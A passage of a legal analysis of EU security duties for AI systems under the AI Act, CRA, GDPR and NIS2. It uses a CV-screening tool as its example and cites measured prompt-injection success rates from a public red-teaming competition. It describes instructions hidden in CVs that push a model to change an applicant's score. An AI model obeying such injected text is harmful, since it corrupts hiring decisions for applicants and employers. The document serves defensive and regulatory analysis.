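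Tamponi and colleagues compare two similar medical systems that use neural networks to detect disease in images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it still worked on images from the United States. Both groups measured how well the system separated sick from healthy cases before and after the images changed, but neither test could have replaced the other.

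The comparison supports the argument, although the attacks on the kidney cancer system would fall under cybersecurity in the AI Act. A system that withstood all of them would still have to be shown to work with a different scanner or population.

Standards are the obvious remedy, but the paper finds the existing and planned ones still too general. The only robustness standard that European bodies had adopted was a technical report giving an overview of methods for neural networks. In its request to the standards organisations, the Commission asks for verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. Its research centre instead recommends a small number of general standards that are still clear enough to apply to specific uses, which the paper calls hardly feasible.

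Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards, more detailed standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests that providers can contribute to. Their account of the problem is more convincing than their solution, because the organisations that are already late with the general standards would have to write many more. Until those standards exist, a provider can at least record which disturbances it tested, why it chose them and how much loss of performance it accepted. An authority can judge those reasons even without an official threshold.

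### General-purpose models

The model host may have duties of its own under Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AGORA, 2024) requires their providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

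Ludvigsen's objection is stronger against Article 55 than against Article 15. Article 8(1) applies the state of the art only to the requirements for high-risk systems, so it does not help define "adequate" in Article 55. Article 55 does mention the state of the art, but in a separate duty to evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on what counts as adequate. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to setting a security goal that names the attackers they intend to defend against, including their own staff and outsiders who do not work for a state. They must then choose measures that meet this goal. The code lists measures such as encrypting the model's parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), restricting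 access to them, and having outside experts test the security. Signatories may use other measures if these achieve the same goal.

These commitments mainly cover theft and unauthorised release. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it. Security duties tied to the state of the art become stricter over time, but closed models can become exempt from these commitments as downloadable models improve.

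Signing the code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The host's compliance also does not discharge the vendor's duty. Even if a host protects its model's parameters perfectly, the model can still follow instructions hidden in a CV.

### What remains for the organisation that uses the system

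The energy company cannot treat the vendor's declaration of conformity as proof of its own security. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the company must still assess under the GDPR's Article 32 whether its processing of CVs is secure. Even a tool that meets every product rule can leak data if the company gives all its staff access to the results. As deployer under the AI Act, the company must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

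Under NIS2, the company may have to demand more security than the CRA requires. According to recital 13 of the CRA, the supply chain measures of essential and important entities could require products that meet stricter security requirements. Member states may also impose such requirements on these entities, and any buyer may set its own. But member states may not use additional national cybersecurity requirements to keep a product that complies with the CRA off the market. The energy company could therefore ask the vendor for the results of its prompt injection tests and refuse to buy the tool without them, even though the vendor may lawfully sell it to others.

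### Standards, guidance and dates

prEN 18282, the European standard meant to spell out the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, is still a draft, so it does not yet create a presumption of conformity. The standards organisations were due to deliver the AI Act standards by April 2025, but Tamponi and colleagues later reported that they were expected in early 2026. Vendors of CRA products also need this standard, because a CRA standard that omits attacks on AI models would not help them meet the third condition of Article 12.

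The Commission also plans guidelines on how the AI Act and the CRA interact, which it announced when it proposed the amending law in November 2025. They could settle how a vendor should account for a model that is part of its AI system but not part of its CRA product. The amending law requires other guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI Act relates to a list of product laws, but that list does not include the CRA.

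The delay in the standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The postponement is now law. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, which corresponds to the final text, on 16 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives 27 July 2026 as the date on which the regulation entered into force. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. There are now two dates:

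- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, education or critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Machinery now follows a separate route, in which the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by the same date.

The first date falls nine days before the CRA applies in full, so a recruitment tool that goes on sale during those nine days formally cannot yet rely on CRA Article 12.

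Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to private companies without meeting Article 15, but it risks losing the exemption if it rebuilds the tool around a better defence.

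## What the standard requires for AI systems in practice

The vendor of the recruitment tool now has to choose specific measures, and these differ greatly in maturity. The table places six of them on the Kalkar levels. The ranking is illustrative and has no official standing. A court could place a measure at a different level, and the placements will change as products improve.

| Control | What it does | Level | Main evidence |
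|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for model weights | Limits who can read or copy the parameters of a trained model | Generally accepted rules | Uses ordinary tools such as MFA and separate administrator accounts |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Makes data unreadable to outsiders | Generally accepted rules | GDPR Article 32 names it, and ordinary software includes it |
| Limits on what an AI agent may do | Restricts the data, tools and actions within the model's reach | State of the art | Products already use lists of permitted commands and human approval |
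| Input and output filtering | Screens text before the model reads it or before its answer takes effect | State of the art, but only as one layer | Companies sell filters, but attackers who adapt get past them |
| Adversarial testing | Has people or programs attack the system to find weaknesses | State of the art, close to generally accepted | Public competitions recur, and the AI Act requires testing of the most capable models |
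| Provable robustness | Proves mathematically that no change within a set limit alters the result | State of science and technology | Proofs cover narrow cases, such as small changes to an image |

The first two controls are ordinary IT security. A model's weights are a file, which a company can protect much as it protects a customer database. In the recruitment example, protecting the weights is the host's job. Encryption protects a CV from eavesdroppers in transit to the host, but it does not prevent prompt injection, because the model has to read the CV in plain text, including any hidden instructions.

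An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails or running commands. The old security rule of giving each program only the access it needs also applies to agents. For example, instructions in a CV cannot make a CV-screening tool send an email if the tool has no function for sending one.

Filters are the hardest control to assess against the standard. They are commercially available, but they must also be effective to count as state of the art. A filter that stops some attacks can qualify as one of several layers of defence, but a vendor that relied on filters alone would struggle to justify that choice.

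Adversarial testing has become routine among the large developers. The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition in which participants attack leading models. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held repeated rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Its partners include public institutes in Britain and the United States. Adversarial testing therefore fits even the AI Act's cautious "generally acknowledged" wording. *AI algorithms under scrutiny* (Beltrán, 2025) reports the complaint that courts have given too little guidance on "state of the art", so a vendor cannot look up a precedent.

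Provable robustness is furthest from being available on the market. A proof requires a limit on how much the input may change. For an image, that limit can be a small difference in the brightness of each pixel. Text has no equally natural limit, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### How often prompt injection still succeeds

The largest public measurement comes from Gray Swan's competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models from late 2025. The models worked as agents in 41 scenarios, including handling email, writing code and operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

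All 13 models failed in some attempts, with failure rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer.

The competition was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But a success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker may try many times. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries.

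Real attempts are not independent, but repeating them does raise the chance of success. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

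Developers have since released newer models, so these rates will soon be out of date. Two findings matter more for the law than the exact numbers. First, the same model can be very safe in one setting and unsafe in another, so the design of the system around it matters a great deal. Second, the rates differed by a factor of 17 between models on sale at the same time, so the choice of model is itself a security measure. A vendor that picks a model with a poor record should document its reasons, as it would for a weak login method.

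### Whether weak defences mean a weak duty

If the vendor buys the best filter available and applicants still manipulate some scores, the vendor has, on a narrow reading, done all that the law requires. On this reading, the state of the art is the best the market offers, and the market offers no reliable defence. The reading has some support, because the GDPR and NIS2 only require organisations to take the state of the art into account, and under C-340/21 a successful attack does not prove a breach of Article 32 GDPR.

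All four laws require security appropriate to the risk. The narrow reading is wrong because it treats the state of the art, which is one factor in that assessment, as the whole duty. If the available defences for a model are weak, the risk stays high and more protection is needed elsewhere. No model on the market always ignores instructions in a CV, but a vendor can build a tool that limits the damage when a model is misled. The vendor can deny the model access to other applicants' files, have a recruiter check its scores, or compare those scores with the results of a simpler method. These compensating controls are all available today.

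The Commission's Joint Research Centre took much the same position in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Its report *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* warned of "limits in the state of the art for securing AI models". It also said that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, so a provider could make up for a weak model with measures elsewhere in the system. The centre did not think this would work for every emerging technology.

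The limits remain, but providers can now measure them. Public test results have made it much harder for a provider to claim, as it plausibly could in 2023, that nobody knows how often an attack on a leading model would succeed. The draft standard for Article 15, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is meant to supply objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a given security goal. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027.

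The law can rule out a use of AI when no combination of controls is enough. Under GDPR Article 36, a controller that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before processing begins, and the authority can ban the processing. Article 9 of the AI Act allows a high-risk system only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Kalkar court reached a similar result for reactors by setting the standard at the level of science and technology, while EU law reaches it with the lower state-of-the-art standard because the risk determines how much protection is required.

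The CRA poses a harder problem because it requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and every informed vendor knows that language models can follow injected instructions. But the CRA calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", so a vendor can argue that its controls prevent attackers from achieving anything useful with an injected instruction. That argument is good for a tool that only drafts summaries for a recruiter to check, but poor for one that rejects applicants automatically, because the attacker wants to change the applicant's score.

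Cost still limits what the GDPR and NIS2 require. If recruiters had to read every CV as closely as before, the tool would save nothing, and an energy company need not spend that much to prevent a trivial harm. But losing a chance of employment is not trivial, so some human checking is a reasonable expense. A company that finds even this too expensive has a reason not to use the tool.

### When the model itself contains personal data

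Attacks also help determine whether the GDPR applies to a model. A model can retain traces of its training data, which an outsider may be able to extract. The Irish data protection authority therefore asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets a demanding test. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

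- that someone extracts personal data from the model directly, and
- that someone obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authority judges each model individually. It looks at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether the training used privacy techniques such as differential privacy (which adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution), and how the developer tested the model. A model that anyone can download needs to be more resistant to attacks than one that only a company's employees can access.

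In this opinion, "state of the art" describes attacks as well as defences. The EDPB lists types of attack that tests could cover, including membership inference, which reveals whether a person's data were in the training set. It adds that passing a test against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. Since the assessment must also consider technological developments, a developer cannot rely indefinitely on a test from 2024. A better extraction method could turn an apparently anonymous model into personal data even if the model has not changed.

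If a model is not anonymous, Article 32 covers its weights as well as the data users send to it. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may also breach the GDPR's accountability principle. The recruitment vendor can avoid much of this trouble by not training a model on old CVs.

### How AI shortens the life of a security measure

AI is also changing how long a measure stays state of the art. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with a researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography, and the work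 took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, so Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) slightly overstated the result when it described the scheme as broken. But users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

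Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after publication according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026).

HAWK was never on the market, so it was never part of the state of the art and no company had to replace it. Its case still matters for assessing other measures, because two years of human review, once a strong reason to trust a new algorithm, is now a weaker one. A vendor that adopts a recent algorithm should be able to replace it without rebuilding the product.

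Faster discovery of vulnerabilities may also shorten the time allowed for patching. The CRA requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from new features. The implementing regulation under NIS2 requires the providers it covers to apply patches within a "reasonable time". Neither law sets a deadline in days. What is reasonable depends partly on how soon an attacker could use the flaw, so a monthly patch cycle that was defensible a few years ago may now be too slow for a program exposed to the internet.

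But the time needed to check a flaw does not fall as fast. Anthropic says that the security community already struggles to verify and fix all the bugs that models find. In a second project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident in the method. A company facing hundreds of bug reports cannot treat them all as urgent. It can patch exposed systems and actively exploited flaws first and record why the rest can wait. The NIS2 implementing regulation also allows a provider to skip a patch whose disadvantages outweigh its benefits, if it documents the reasons.

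### Language models in security work

Ludvigsen argues against companies using language models for their own security work, however quickly the models can find flaws. In his view, they give wrong answers too often for work in which a system may handle thousands of queries per second and even accuracy near 99% is not enough. He also objects that they are black boxes, while good security requires developers to understand every component. He suggests surrounding the model with other systems, using rule-based AI whose behaviour is predictable, or not using language models for some tasks at all.

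His evidence on programming is out of date. He concludes from 2022 and 2023 studies of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that language models can write only the simplest systems. The HAWK attack alone shows how much more capable models have become. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the generally available version has safeguards to block certain cybersecurity tasks, which a developer would have little reason to block if its model could not do them.

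A model that is good at finding flaws may not be good at fixing them, however. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. The model's changes passed the functional tests in 59.8% of cases but the security tests in only 19.0%. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in such results, but the findings support Ludvigsen's caution about unreviewed code.

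The error rate alone therefore matters less than whether someone can check the output before it has consequences. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish and see that it worked, so the model's many failed ideas only wasted time. When a model disconnects computers from a company's network in real time, no one checks its output first, so Ludvigsen's argument still holds for such uses.

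The Cypriot company Clone Systems has tried to prepare such a product for the CRA. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's security monitoring tool, SEUXDR, which collects alerts from customers' computers and uses a language model to choose how to respond. The computers carry out only commands on an approved list. If the model is unavailable or proposes something outside its permitted playbook, fixed rules take over, and an operator can review what it did.

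Six engineers identified 30 risks, rated 12 of them critical, and assigned 65 controls, ten of them specific to AI. AI and autonomous operation had the fewest risks (four) but tied with application and interface security for the most controls (14). For the model's automatic responses, the evidence includes decision logs, records of human approval, a test of the kill switch and a plan for undoing mistaken actions. These safeguards are close to Ludvigsen's remedy of surrounding a model with other systems, and they show how much work that remedy takes.

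Most of the gaps the engineers found were in the paperwork. A control often existed, but nobody had approved the policy behind it or filed the evidence. A rehearsal of the CRA's 24-hour warning for actively exploited vulnerabilities showed that only one person had an account on the reporting portal and that nobody had written down how to get legal approval.

The study is a useful worked example but weak evidence of compliance. Clone Systems employs most of the authors, no outside auditor checked the results, and the declaration of conformity was unfinished. Koutidis and colleagues also assume that the company may assess the product itself. They do not say whether SEUXDR, an "important product", follows harmonised standards or a recognised alternative, or relies on the exception for open-source software whose technical documentation is public.

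### A security file for the CV-screening tool

The recruitment vendor can keep a much shorter file. The illustration below, from December 2026, assumes that the tool ranks applicants for a recruiter and never rejects anyone by itself.

| Risk | Chosen measures | Rejected measure and reason | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a CV changes the score | Pass on only text that a human reader could see; give the model no tools and one CV at a time; show the recruiter the original CV; compare models' test results before choosing one | A filter alone, because attackers who adapt get past it | 1 March 2027, and before any change of model |
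| A changed or poisoned model distorts the ranking | Fix the model version by contract; run the same set of test CVs before each update | Provable robustness, because no suitable product exists for free text | 1 March 2027, and before each update |
| An outsider steals CVs | Encrypt them in transit and storage; require security keys for administrators; have the host delete each CV after scoring | Text-message codes, because a fake login page can capture them | 1 June 2027 |
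| The model reveals an applicant's data | Forbid the host by contract to train on the CVs | Training a model on past CVs, because the vendor would have to prove that nobody could extract them | 1 June 2027, and before any plan to train |
| Someone discovers a flaw in a component | Keep a list of all components; send security updates separately; give two people access to the reporting portal | A fixed monthly patch cycle, because it is too slow for a flaw that attackers already use | 1 March 2027, with a rehearsal |

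The first row carries the most remaining risk. A recruiter may trust a high score and never read the CV of an honest applicant further down the list. The energy company should therefore have its recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs without seeing the scores, and record this measure in its own file under GDPR Article 32.

The file also needs a rule for when to switch off the scores. The vendor could include manipulated CVs in the test cases and decide in advance how many may reach the shortlist. If a new model lets through more than that, and no other control brings the number back within the limit, the vendor switches off the scores and leaves only the summaries, clearly marked as unverified, until the system passes a later test.
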